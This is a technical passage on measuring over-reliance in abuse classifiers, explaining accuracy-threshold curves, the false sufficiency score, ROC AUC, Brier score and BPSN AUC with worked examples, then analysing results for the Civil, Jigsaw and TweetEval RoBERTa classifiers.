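When nobody has such data yet, or several uses are possible, an evaluator can compute accuracy on the challenge set at every threshold and plot it as an accuracy-threshold curve. Nejadgholi and colleagues used this curve to compare abuse classifiers.

1. Run the classifier on every text in the challenge set. Save the unrounded scores and the version of the model.
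2. Plot two histograms on one axis from 0 to 1, with the scores of the abusive texts in one and those of the harmless texts in the other.
3. For each threshold, add the number of abusive texts at or above it to the number of harmless texts below it, and divide by the total number of texts.
4. Plot these accuracies against the thresholds.
5. Mark the thresholds that people actually use, and note both error rates at each.

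The histograms come before the curve because they explain its shape. Any threshold in a wide gap between the two groups of scores works, but no threshold works well if the groups almost completely overlap.

On a balanced set, the formula for accuracy given earlier can be rewritten for a threshold t as

accuracy(t) = 1/2 + (true positive rate(t) − false positive rate(t)) / 2.

The height of the curve above 50% is thus half the gap between the two rates. At a threshold of 0, the classifier flags everything, so both rates are 100% and accuracy is 50%. Accuracy is also 50% when the threshold is above the highest score, because the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold rises between these points, accuracy changes only when it passes a text's score. With n texts, passing a harmless one raises accuracy by 1/n, since the classifier no longer flags it, and passing an abusive one lowers accuracy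 by 1/n. If harmless texts score higher than abusive ones, the curve can fall below 50%, as SiftNinja's did.

The position of the peak helps identify the kind of error. At thresholds well below the peak, most errors are false positives, and at thresholds well above it, most are misses. A system that returns only a few distinct scores has only a few points on its curve, as may a language model that states its confidence in round numbers.

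### A worked example

Suppose two classifiers, P and Q, score the same eight texts. All eight express negative emotion about a group, and four are abusive.

| Texts | Scores from P | Scores from Q |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 |
| Not abusive | 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 |

Both classifiers rank the texts perfectly, scoring every abusive text higher than every harmless one, but their accuracies are very different at most thresholds. In the next table, "caught" is how many of the four abusive texts were flagged, and "wrongly flagged" is how many of the four harmless texts were.

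| Threshold | P: caught | P: wrongly flagged | P: accuracy | Q: caught | Q: wrongly flagged | Q: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 2 | 75% | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 87.5% | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 3 | 0 | 87.5% | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 75% | 4 | 3 | 62.5% |
| 0.945 | 1 | 0 | 62.5% | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

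At a threshold of 0.5, P's only mistake is flagging the harmless text that scored 0.60. Q flags all eight texts, as would a classifier that treated negative emotion as sufficient for abuse. Q scores the abusive texts slightly higher, so it does respond to context, but the difference is so small that it affects decisions only at very high thresholds.

P's accuracy rises to 100% at thresholds above 0.60 and up to 0.70, then falls gradually. Q's accuracy stays at 50% until 0.88, reaches 100% only between 0.94 and 0.95, and is back at 50% above 0.98. P is at least 75% accurate across a range of thresholds 0.70 wide, compared with only 0.07 for Q. An evaluator who computed accuracy in steps of 0.1 would miss Q's peak and conclude that its accuracy never exceeds 62.5%.

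### Thresholds that nobody will use

Operators don't deploy a classifier at every threshold. An operator who knows about the narrow range of thresholds that works can set Q to 0.945 and get perfect results on these texts, so the classifier's failures at 0.5 or 0.7 may seem irrelevant.

Measuring accuracy at every threshold is useful when someone has to compare classifiers before knowing how they will be used. This happens when a team publishes a classifier for others to download, or a company wants one classifier for several products. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, note that the proportion of positive cases and the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error are often unclear during evaluation and become clear only at deployment. They also report two standard criticisms of fixing the threshold at 0.5. It is often not the best value even on balanced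 data, and the best value for one use may not be the best for another.

However, an example in the same work supports the objection. It compares two models by expected loss, the average penalty for their errors over a range of possible uses. With a threshold of 0.5, model A has a loss of 0.510 and model B a loss of 0.375, so B looks better. When the threshold adapts to each use to flag a suitable share of cases, A's loss falls to 0.188 and B's to 0.248. A is therefore the better model if its threshold is set well, and the same could be true of Q. A curve that is low at most thresholds shows that a classifier depends heavily on tuning, which is a weaker criticism than being unable to tell the texts apart.

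This dependence matters less in practice when the good thresholds are stable. Q's best range is 0.01 wide and is based on eight texts, so a few new texts or a small update to the model could easily put scores on the wrong side of it. P's best range is ten times as wide, and a threshold slightly outside it adds only one error.

If even the highest point of the curve is low, no threshold will make the classifier accurate. Hartmann and colleagues cite a sweep by Gervais and colleagues (2025), who compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of incivility. The best F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) at any threshold was 0.33.

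### When to restrict the sweep

An evaluator who knows something about how the classifier will be used should drop the thresholds that this use rules out. This can reverse which classifier looks better. For a tool like Automoderator, only thresholds from 0.95 upwards are possible. At 0.95, neither P nor Q flags a harmless text, but Q flags all four abusive texts and P flags one. Q is at least as accurate as P at every threshold from there to 1. If the operator will instead choose a threshold between 0.5 and 0.8, P is clearly better, because Q's accuracy is 50% throughout that range. The evaluator should choose the range before looking at the curves, because with two classifiers like these, they could otherwise pick a range that favours either one.

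Restricting the comparison to a range of scores is right when the threshold itself is fixed, for example because software imposes a minimum or because users will leave the default alone. Often, though, the limit is how many posts people can review. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also describe thresholds for this situation, set to flag a chosen percentage of cases, whatever score that requires. If P and Q each flag the top half of the eight texts, both classify every text correctly. They would also be equally useful to a moderator who works down a list sorted by score. Meta does something similar with unclear posts, deciding what reviewers see first by the likelihood of a violation, its severity and how fast the post is spreading.

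The percentage flagged has to be a percentage of ordinary comments, because a challenge set contains far more abuse and far more of the concept than normal traffic does. If reviewers can handle 2% of all comments, the evaluator should find the threshold at which each classifier flags 2% of a normal sample, then measure its accuracy on the challenge set at that threshold.

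## What the area under the curve measures

Accuracy-threshold curves are hard to compare by eye when they cross, so Nejadgholi and colleagues reduce each curve to one number. They take the area under the curve, which is the classifier's average accuracy over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and subtract it from one:

false sufficiency score = 1 − area under the accuracy-threshold curve.

A lower area is better. The paper labels it "AUC_Challenge", but in machine learning "AUC" usually means ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abusive text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier can do perfectly on one of these measures and badly on the other.

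### From an area to two averages

With TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, the earlier formula for accuracy on a balanced set is ½(1 + TPR(t) − FPR(t)). Averaging over all thresholds gives

area = ½(1 + average TPR − average FPR).

Take an abusive text with a score of 0.85. The classifier flags it at every threshold up to 0.85 and at none above, so it flags the text over 85% of the range. In the same way, it flags a text with score s over a fraction s of the range. The true positive rate is the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags, so its average over all thresholds is the mean of these fractions, which is the mean score of the abusive texts. By the same argument, the average false positive rate is the mean score of the harmless texts. Therefore

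area = ½(1 + mean score of abusive texts − mean score of harmless texts),

false sufficiency score = ½[(1 − mean score of abusive texts) + mean score of harmless texts].

An ideal classifier would score every abusive text 1 and every harmless text 0. The first term in the square brackets is the average distance of the abusive texts' scores from 1, and the second is the average distance of the harmless texts' scores from 0. On a balanced set, half their sum is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance of all the scores from their ideal values.

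Classifier P from the worked example has mean scores of 0.85 and 0.325, so its false sufficiency score is ½(0.15 + 0.325) = 0.2375. Q's means are 0.965 and 0.91, which gives 0.4725. An evaluator needs only the two means to calculate the score, so they can't miss a narrow peak by computing the curve in steps that are too large.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers unbalanced sets. If an operator draws the threshold uniformly at random from 0 to 1, and every ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error is equally likely, the expected loss is the mean absolute error. They consider choosing a threshold this way reasonable only if nobody will know the costs or the share of positive cases, even when the classifier is in use.

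The false sufficiency score is a new use of the gap between the two means, which medical statisticians have long used and call the discrimination slope. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* defines it as the difference in mean predicted risk between people with and without a disease. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, credits a 2008 paper with showing that this slope equals the average of TPR − FPR over all thresholds, a result the derivation above relies on.

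The false sufficiency score is also the share of the challenge set that a platform would get wrong, on average, if it removed each post with a probability equal to its score. A post scoring 0.85, for example, would have an 85% chance of removal.

### Why a value near 0.5 does not identify over-reliance

A classifier that gives every text a score of 1 because every text contains the concept is the pure case of false global sufficiency, or complete over-reliance on the concept. Its mean scores for harmless and abusive texts are both 1, so its false sufficiency score is 0.5, the middle of the scale. Every other classifier whose two means are equal also gets 0.5. The false sufficiency score can exceed 0.5 only if the harmless texts score higher on average than the abusive ones.

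Suppose a third classifier, R, scores the same eight texts.

| Classifier | Abusive | Not abusive | Two means | False sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.965 and 0.91 | 0.4725 |
| R | 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.06 and 0.01 | 0.475 |

At every threshold from 0.09 to 0.88, including 0.5, Q flags all eight texts and R flags none. Yet their false sufficiency scores are almost identical, because the score depends only on the gap between the two means, not on their values. R doesn't treat negative emotion as enough to label a text abusive. It may react mainly to slurs, as SiftNinja seemed to. A classifier that assigned scores at random would also have a false sufficiency score near 0.5.

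Nejadgholi and colleagues reason that the more a classifier treats the concept as sufficient, the less it separates the two halves of the challenge set. That is right, but poor separation also has other causes. They warn against using their metrics as absolute scores and recommend them only for comparing classifiers. Even a comparison can mislead, since R scores slightly worse than Q even though R flags nothing. They avoid this problem in their study by also plotting the scores of both halves.

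The error rates at the thresholds people use distinguish Q from R. At a threshold of 0.5, Q has a false positive rate of 100%, while R has a rate of 0% and misses all the abuse. Reporting the two means alongside the false sufficiency score is another easy safeguard.

A high false positive rate doesn't show that the concept is responsible, so the evaluator also needs the controls without the concept. Negative emotion is the likely cause if Q scores the harmless controls at about 0.1, but not if it also scores them at 0.9.

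### Rescaling the scores

Subtracting 0.88 from each of Q's scores and multiplying the result by 10 gives 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the abusive texts, and 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for the harmless ones. This doesn't change the order of the texts, so ROC AUC is still 1. But the false sufficiency score falls from 0.4725 to 0.225, which is better than P's.

Rescaling can also work in the other direction. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change its ROC AUC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. Dividing P's scores by 100 would likewise leave its ROC AUC at 1 but raise its false sufficiency score from 0.2375 to 0.497.

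Whether this sensitivity is a defect depends on how the scores will be used. Some teams recalibrate a classifier before using it, which means they use labelled data to learn how to convert its scores into accurate probabilities, normally without changing their order. The original spacing of the scores doesn't matter to these teams, so the false sufficiency score may lead them to reject a classifier that would have worked well. The same is true for teams that will tune the threshold carefully. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical and experimental work showing that choosing the best threshold is equivalent to recalibrating.

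Other users use the scores unadjusted, with a default threshold. For them, Q flags nearly every harmless text that expresses negative emotion, which its ROC AUC of 1 would not show. The false sufficiency score is more informative than the ROC AUC here because it depends on how the scores are spaced.

Recalibration may not help Q in practice, because a team has to learn the conversion from ordinary comments and then apply it to all of them. The stretch that helped Q is justified only if ordinary comments that score around 0.88 are almost never abusive. If most comments with negative emotion on the platform are abusive, recalibration will keep the scores of all such comments high, including the harmless ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that a small or biased labelled sample can produce probabilities worse than the original scores.

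If the scores are meant to be probabilities, a further problem is that the mean absolute error is not a "proper" measure. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure proper if, on average, no other scores do better than the correct probabilities. Suppose 70% of the texts of a certain kind are abusive. A classifier that scores each of them 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. One that scores them all 1 has an expected error of 0.3, so the false sufficiency score is better for an overconfident classifier.

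For example, rounding P's scores to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 raises the harmless text's score from 0.60 to 1, so no threshold can then separate it from the abusive texts. ROC AUC falls from 1 to 0.875, but the false sufficiency score improves from 0.2375 to 0.125. Evaluators should therefore be careful when comparing a classifier that gives graded scores with one that gives mostly 0s and 1s.

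### What other measures assume about the threshold

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that a measure makes sense only together with a way of choosing the threshold. The table shows their approach applied to four measures of the same eight texts.

| Measure | Assumption about the threshold | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sufficiency score (lower is better) | Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.2375 | 0.4725 | 0.475 |
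| ROC AUC (higher is better) | Every share of texts to flag is equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | The operator treats scores as probabilities and sets the threshold by the costs of errors | 0.087 | 0.415 | 0.442 |
| Accuracy at the best threshold | The operator already knows the right labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Baranovski shows that ROC AUC and the discrimination slope average the same quantity, TPR − FPR, with different weights. The slope gives equal weight to equal stretches of the score scale, whereas ROC AUC gives equal weight to flagging the top 10% of texts, the top 20%, and so on. All of Q's scores lie between 0.88 and 0.98, so moving the threshold across that tenth of the scale changes the share of texts flagged from all to none. This is why Q does so badly on the slope and perfectly on ROC AUC.

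ROC AUC suits a team of moderators who work down a ranked list but don't yet know how far they will get. When the cut-off is known, ROC AUC can favour the wrong classifier. In Baranovski's example, two models each rank ten loan applicants, five of whom would repay. Model A has a ROC AUC of 0.80 and model B has 0.72. But a lender with money for three loans should use B, because its top three applicants all repay, while one of A's top three defaults. A's ROC AUC is higher because it ranks applicants better further down the list, where the order doesn't affect who gets a loan.

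**The Brier score** is the mean squared distance between the scores and the ideal scores of 1 and 0. It is proper, and rounding P's scores worsens it from 0.087 to 0.125. It suits an operator who weighs the two kinds of error against each other. If removing a harmless post is three times as bad as missing an abusive one, the operator should set the threshold at 0.75, so that a post is flagged only when the probability of abuse is at least 75%. The Brier score averages the resulting loss over all such ratios. Flores and colleagues recommend it when the threshold is uncertain and each decision is independent of the others. They had a language model go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that fewer than 15% used the Brier score.

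On a challenge set, however, the Brier score depends not only on over-reliance but also on how closely a classifier's scores match the rate of abuse in that set. Suppose that 95% of comments with negative emotion on a platform are abusive, and that one classifier scores every such comment 0.95 while another scores them all 0.5. Neither uses the context, and both have a false sufficiency score of 0.5. Their Brier scores on the challenge set are 0.45 and 0.25. The first classifier does worse only because its scores match the platform, where abuse is much more common among these comments than in the challenge set.

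**Accuracy at the best threshold** is an upper limit. It shows whether any threshold would work, but an operator who picks a threshold on one set of texts can't count on the same accuracy on another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the corresponding bound in their framework optimistic and unrealistic. Van Calster and colleagues also object to choosing a threshold by maximising a statistic that weights false positives and false negatives equally, as accuracy on a balanced set does. To use this measure, an evaluator can pick the threshold on half of the templates and report accuracy on the other half.

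None of the four measures is ideal when the evaluator knows roughly which thresholds are plausible. Flores and colleagues developed a version of the Brier score for this situation that averages only over a chosen range of thresholds. An evaluator can average accuracy from a to b in the same way by replacing every score below a with a and every score above b with b, rescaling the results so that a becomes 0 and b becomes 1, and using the formula for the area. Between 0.5 and 0.8, P's average accuracy is 92% and Q's is 50%. Between 0.95 and 1, P's is 50% and Q's is 65%. More generally, Baranovski advises comparing models under the policy that will be in force or, if nobody knows it yet, under several plausible ones.

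### Adapting the subgroup measures

ROC AUC is more useful for detecting over-reliance when the evaluator chooses carefully which texts to compare. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw (2019) developed AUC measures of this kind in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* to test whether toxicity classifiers treat comments that mention a certain identity differently. They call these comments the subgroup and all others the background. Two of their measures also work for a concept such as negative emotion, with the texts that contain the concept as the subgroup and the controls as the background.

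- Subgroup AUC compares abusive and harmless texts that both contain the concept. It is simply the ROC AUC of the challenge set.
- "Background positive, subgroup negative" AUC, or BPSN AUC, compares abusive texts *without* the concept with harmless texts that contain it. A low value means that harmless texts with negative emotion tend to outscore real abuse without it.

BPSN AUC can reveal a fault that subgroup AUC misses. Borkan and colleagues tested the first version of Perspective's toxicity classifier on 77,000 short templated sentences. For sentences with the word "homosexual", subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the classifier almost always ranked toxic ones above harmless ones. But BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. BPSN AUC was 0.91 for a later version that Jigsaw had trained to reduce this bias.

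Q could have the same fault in a more extreme form. Suppose it gives four abusive controls scores of 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, and scores all harmless controls below 0.2. It then ranks texts perfectly within the challenge set and within the controls. But its harmless texts with negative emotion all score at least 0.88, so each outranks every abusive control, and BPSN AUC is 0. If R scores its abusive controls between 0.04 and 0.09, its BPSN AUC is 1. BPSN AUC therefore distinguishes Q from R, which the false sufficiency score could not do.

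A low subgroup AUC indicates a different fault. The classifier can't tell abusive from harmless texts when all of them contain the concept. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) reports a severe case in a BERT model trained to detect misogyny in Italian. The model's F1 score was about 0.82 on ordinary test data. But its average subgroup AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on 1,908 templated sentences in which every identity term appeared equally often in hateful and harmless contexts. Changing the threshold or recalibrating the scores can't fix such a poor ranking.

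Because an identity term is not evidence of abuse, Borkan and colleagues can also ask that harmless comments score about the same with and without it. They measure departures from this with two "average equality gaps", whose ideal value is 0. But negative emotion is evidence of abuse, so even a good classifier will tend to score harmless texts that contain it somewhat higher than harmless texts that don't, and that gap is not in itself an error. BPSN AUC avoids this problem because abusive texts should outrank harmless ones whatever emotions they contain.

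The other change is to compute ROC AUC on the controls alone as well. The abusive controls contain no negative emotion words, and such abuse is often implicit, as in "[group] belong in a zoo". A classifier may give it a low score because it misses the implied meaning, which would lower BPSN AUC without any over-reliance. If ROC AUC on the controls is high and BPSN AUC is low, negative emotion is the likely cause. If both are low, the classifier may just be bad at recognising implicit abuse.

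Unlike raw accuracy, these measures don't depend on the proportion of abusive texts. An evaluator can therefore compute them on real comments without balancing the two classes, provided somebody has labelled the comments for the concept. Borkan and colleagues had raters mark the identities mentioned in 450,000 comments, and they found more bias in tests on the real comments than on the templated sentences. A similar dataset for emotions would have to record who feels the emotion and whom it concerns.

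### What to report, and how certain it is

A report on a challenge set should contain at least the following:

- the histograms and error rates that accompany the accuracy-threshold curve, with the two means and the false sufficiency score;
- the same error rates on the controls;
- subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and the ROC AUC of the controls;
- the number of templates as well as the number of texts, and an interval for each main figure.

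Van Calster and colleagues likewise count a plot of the scores for each class among the essentials for medical models.

The interval should show how much a figure might change with a different selection of texts. The percentile bootstrap is a common way to compute it. The evaluator draws texts at random from the set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. After computing the figure on many samples, often 1,000, the evaluator reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In simulations by Enserro and Miller (*Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, 2025), percentile bootstrap intervals were the most reliable kind for several measures of how much one model improves on another, including the difference between two discrimination slopes, which is twice the difference between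 two false sufficiency scores.

The standard procedure assumes that the texts are independent, but texts from the same template are not. For each emotion in the set that Nejadgholi's team wrote, the evaluator should therefore draw five templates from each half and keep all eight texts from each. If the templates come in matched pairs, such as an insult and the sentence that objects to it, the evaluator should draw both templates in a pair together.

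Suppose a classifier gives all eight versions of each template the same score. The five abusive templates score 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, and the five harmless ones score 0.80, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The false sufficiency score is 0.25. If the evaluator treats the 80 texts as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.3. Resampling whole templates instead gives an interval from about 0.1 to 0.4, nearly three times as wide. This interval is still somewhat too narrow, because with only five templates in each half the bootstrap underestimates the standard error by about a tenth.

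To compare two classifiers, the evaluator should score both on the same templates in each resample and compute an interval for the difference between their scores. Some templates are hard for every classifier, so scores vary with which templates are drawn, and using the same templates for both largely cancels this variation. The difference can therefore be clear even if the classifiers' separate intervals overlap.

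## What the test found in three abuse classifiers

In 2023, Nejadgholi and colleagues tested three publicly available classifiers on both of their challenge sets. All three did poorly on the set taken from HateCheck, and one gave hateful descriptions and denunciations of hate the same average score. The three classifiers are versions of RoBERTa, an improved form of BERT that Facebook AI released in 2019, so the results describe the abuse classifiers of that period.

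### The three classifiers

The study names each classifier after its training data. A group that publishes as s-nlp, not Google's Jigsaw unit, trained the "Jigsaw" classifier on comments that the unit had released for public competitions.

| | Jigsaw | Civil Comments ("Civil") | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training texts | About 2 million | More than 1.8 million | About 12,000 |
| Source of the texts | Wikipedia talk pages and news websites | News websites | Twitter |
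| Positive label | Toxic | Toxic | Offensive |

Crowd workers labeled the data for the two toxicity classifiers. For the Civil data, they used the definition Hanu gives in *unbiased toxic roberta*: a toxic comment is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and somewhat likely to make people leave a discussion.

TweetEval's labels follow a different rule. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) counts a tweet as offensive if it contains a targeted insult or threat, even a veiled one, or any profanity. A tweet with swearing about a bad day therefore counts as offensive. The team found the tweets by searching for phrases that often occur in offensive messages, such as "she is", and for political terms such as "MAGA" and "antifa". A third of the training tweets are offensive.

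All three classifiers scored reasonably well on ordinary test data. s-nlp reports a ROC AUC of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.76 on Jigsaw for its *roberta toxicity classifier*. In *TweetEval*, Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) tested several versions of their classifier. The version that matches the published model, which started from RoBERTa and continued training on tweets, had an average F1 score of 0.805 over the offensive and non-offensive classes. (The 2023 study quotes 0.771, the result for a version trained on tweets from scratch.) The best system in the original competition on this data reached 0.829.

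Civil is the only one of the three whose developers trained it to be fair to particular groups. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* explains how the company tried to stop the model from treating neutral identity terms as signs of toxicity. Raters had marked which identities some of the comments mentioned, and Unitary trained the model to predict these identities as well as toxicity, so that it would learn to tell the two apart. Unitary also gave mistakes about toxicity more weight in training when a comment had identity labels.

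This objective covers only part of what the first challenge set tests. Hanu lists nine identity labels, which include women, gay people, Muslims and black people but not immigrants or trans people. More importantly, the objective concerns mentions of a group and doesn't discourage the model from relying on negative words. Unitary warns that its models, including this one, are likely to classify comments containing insults or swear words as toxic whatever the writer's intent. In its example, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70%, and removing "stupid" lowers the score to 0.05%, though Unitary doesn't specify which of its models produced these figures. The writer complains of being tired in both versions, so the higher score comes from the disparaging word rather than from negative feeling in general.

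Anyone repeating the test on Civil needs to check which copy they have. The study used the Hugging Face copy, which Hanu warns gives different results from the one in Detoxify, Unitary's own software library. Hanu and Thewlis later replaced the library's version with a model trained on the Wikipedia comments as well.

### The scores

The table gives the false sufficiency scores from the study. In brackets is the gap between the mean score of the abusive texts and that of the harmless ones. The study doesn't print these gaps, but they follow from the formula in the previous section:

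gap = 1 − 2 × false sufficiency score.

An ideal classifier would have a false sufficiency score of 0 and a gap of 1.

| Challenge set | Civil | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected groups (from HateCheck) | 0.41 (0.18) | 0.40 (0.20) | 0.50 (0.00) |
| Other groups: disgust | 0.13 (0.74) | 0.08 (0.84) | 0.36 (0.28) |
| Other groups: anger | 0.35 (0.30) | 0.28 (0.44) | 0.36 (0.28) |
| Other groups: sadness | 0.19 (0.62) | 0.14 (0.72) | 0.35 (0.30) |
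| Other groups: fear | 0.25 (0.50) | 0.22 (0.56) | 0.35 (0.30) |

### Denunciations of hate

On the HateCheck set, TweetEval's gap is zero to within rounding. Its accuracy averaged over all thresholds is 50%, the same as a classifier that ignores the texts would get. Nejadgholi and colleagues describe its accuracy-threshold curve as low over the whole range. Because the average is 50%, if the curve rises above 50% at some thresholds, it must fall below 50% at others.

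Jigsaw and Civil did only a little better, with average accuracies of 60% and 59%. Perspective and the two BERT models scored similarly on the same two HateCheck tests in 2020, at 57% to 59%, although each of those figures comes from a single threshold. A gap of 0.20 would arise if, for example, hateful descriptions scored 0.95 on average and denunciations 0.75. A platform that removed everything scoring above 0.5 would then remove most of the denunciations.

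The study's histograms show that, over a wide range of thresholds, all three classifiers labelled most texts in *both* halves as abusive. Their errors are therefore mostly false positives, as expected if they over-rely on the concept. This rules out the alternative explanation from the previous section, that a false sufficiency score near 0.5 comes from a classifier that flags almost nothing.

It is less certain that negative emotion is the concept responsible, because the set has no controls to rule out reactions to slurs or group names. The safer conclusion is that all three classifiers did badly at recognising when someone is objecting to hate. Some later models had the same difficulty. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 got 80% of these denunciations wrong and Mistral 42%.

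### Disgust, anger, sadness and fear

Jigsaw and Civil did much better on the second set, particularly on disgust, where Jigsaw's average accuracy was 92%. In the published curves for disgust, Jigsaw's accuracy is high over a wide range of thresholds, while TweetEval's is high only in a small range. TweetEval can therefore separate the two halves to some extent, but an operator would have to find the right threshold first.

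The second set is probably easier. It mostly names groups that people seldom attack online, such as teachers and football players. Its harmless texts also tend to report feelings, whereas a denunciation has to mention the abuse it objects to. The mismatch in emotion words between the two halves, described earlier, may also have made it easier, so Jigsaw's 0.08 on disgust is only weak evidence that the classifier uses context.

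Anger was the hardest emotion for both Jigsaw and Civil. TweetEval's scores hardly varied between emotions, so the size of its disadvantage depended on the emotion. Its false sufficiency score was nearly three times Civil's on disgust, but the two were almost equal on anger, at 0.36 and 0.35.

The study doesn't explain why anger is harder. The classifiers may have over-relied on anger by giving high scores to harmless texts about angry people. Or they may have given low scores to abusive texts such as "All doctors are abhorrent", perhaps because "abhorrent" is an unusual insult, and that would not be over-reliance. Separate mean scores for the harmless and abusive texts would show which happened, but the paper plots only the disgust curve and prints only the combined scores.

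### How many templates the differences rest on

Nejadgholi and colleagues don't give intervals for their scores, but a calculation shows how large a difference between two classifiers could come from the wording of a single template. In the second set, each half of an emotion has five templates, so one template can change the difference in that half's mean by at most 0.2 and the difference in the false sufficiency score by at most 0.1. This happens when one classifier scores all eight versions of the template 0 and the other scores them all 1. In the HateCheck set, which has about 20 templates in each half, the limit for the false sufficiency score is about 0.025.

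On the HateCheck set, TweetEval scores 0.09 lower than Civil and 0.10 lower than Jigsaw. These gaps must come from at least four templates, and probably many more, since classifiers rarely disagree completely. On disgust, the difference of 0.23 between TweetEval and Civil must come from at least three of the ten templates. One odd sentence is therefore unlikely to explain these differences.

Jigsaw leads Civil by only 0.01 on the HateCheck set, which is too little to favor either classifier. The difference would disappear if Civil had scored 0.4 better on a single template, and rounding alone could account for most of it. Jigsaw also leads on all four emotions, by between 0.03 and 0.07, which makes it somewhat more likely that Jigsaw really is better on texts of this kind. But one template could produce any of these four differences too, so finding out would require new templates.

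The same calculation applies to anger. Anger is 0.10 worse than fear for Civil and 0.06 worse for Jigsaw, so a single difficult template might be enough to put anger last. The differences between anger and disgust are about twice as large or more, so a single template can't explain them.

Civil was trained with a fairness objective and Jigsaw was not, but Civil did no better than Jigsaw on statements about protected groups. This suggests that a model sold as "unbiased" with respect to identity terms still needs a separate test for negative emotion. It doesn't show that the objective failed, because the two models also have different training data and the objective was meant to fix a different fault.

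### Why TweetEval did worst

TweetEval differs from the other two classifiers in several ways at once, and the study can't separate them.

**The amount of labelled data** is the most obvious difference, since Civil had about 150 times as many labelled texts as TweetEval. Harmless texts that express negative emotion about a group may be so rare among 12,000 tweets that TweetEval had little chance to learn from them. Barbieri's team drew their training data from 13,240 tweets, only 1,074 of which contain an insult or threat to a group.

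**The kind of text** differs too. TweetEval was trained on short tweets, half of them found through political search terms. Cardiff NLP's *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Offensive Language Identification* also describes a first stage of training on far more Twitter text, about 58 million unlabelled tweets.

Some of TweetEval's "errors" may be correct, depending on how the label is defined. Under the rule that Zampieri's team used, TweetEval should flag the 21 of HateCheck's 141 denunciations that contain swear words, and arguably also the 36 that mention slurs.

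That can't be the whole explanation if TweetEval's scores were generally high, as the histograms suggest. If the hateful descriptions averaged 0.8, for example, the denunciations must have too. Then even if TweetEval scored all 57 disputed denunciations at 1, the other 84 would have to average about 0.66, and most of those would still be false positives at a threshold of 0.5 under any of the definitions. The definition also does little to explain the second set, where the printed harmless examples contain no swearing and no clear insult to the group.

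A researcher could test the first explanation by training RoBERTa on 12,000 comments chosen at random from the Civil data and running it on both sets. If it did as badly as TweetEval, a lack of data would be the likely cause. If it did about as well as Civil, the tweets or their labels would be the more likely cause. The study doesn't report how often negative emotion accompanies the positive label in each training set, so counting this would also help. Nejadgholi and colleagues advise users of their metrics to check independently that a concept is important for the label and prone to over-representation in training data, since the metrics may otherwise mean something different.

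### What a user of these classifiers can take from the results

The scores are meant only for comparing classifiers, and a good score doesn't prove that a classifier is sound. Someone choosing among these three in 2023 for a forum where people discuss discrimination would have had good reason to reject TweetEval. Jigsaw and Civil both confused denunciations with hate, so they would have needed further testing before being deployed there.

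People still use these models, and Hugging Face counted about 75,000 downloads of Civil in a month in mid-2026. Researchers often use such classifiers to measure toxicity, where over-reliance is harder to notice than when it gets a post deleted. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) used Civil to score hateful texts that language models had refused to rewrite politely. For almost all the language models, the refused texts scored as more toxic on average than the datasets they came from. If Civil reacts strongly to insulting words, this result may partly reflect that language models refuse texts with more insulting words, whatever the texts mean.

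The risk is similar when researchers measure how offensive a debate is. *Involvement drives complexity of language in online debates* (2025) used a RoBERTa classifier trained on Twitter data to label tweets as offensive or not. If such a classifier shares TweetEval's fault, it will overstate how offensive a debate is when many people in it angrily describe their own mistreatment. Researchers can check for this by reading a sample of the flagged tweets and counting how many only report or condemn abuse.

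## Measuring a concept's influence from inside the model

Writing and checking a good challenge set takes a lot of work, so Nejadgholi and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't need one. It requires a list of words for the concept and access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The test measures how the classifier's logit, the final layer's number before rescaling, changes when the classifier's representation of a text moves slightly towards the concept.

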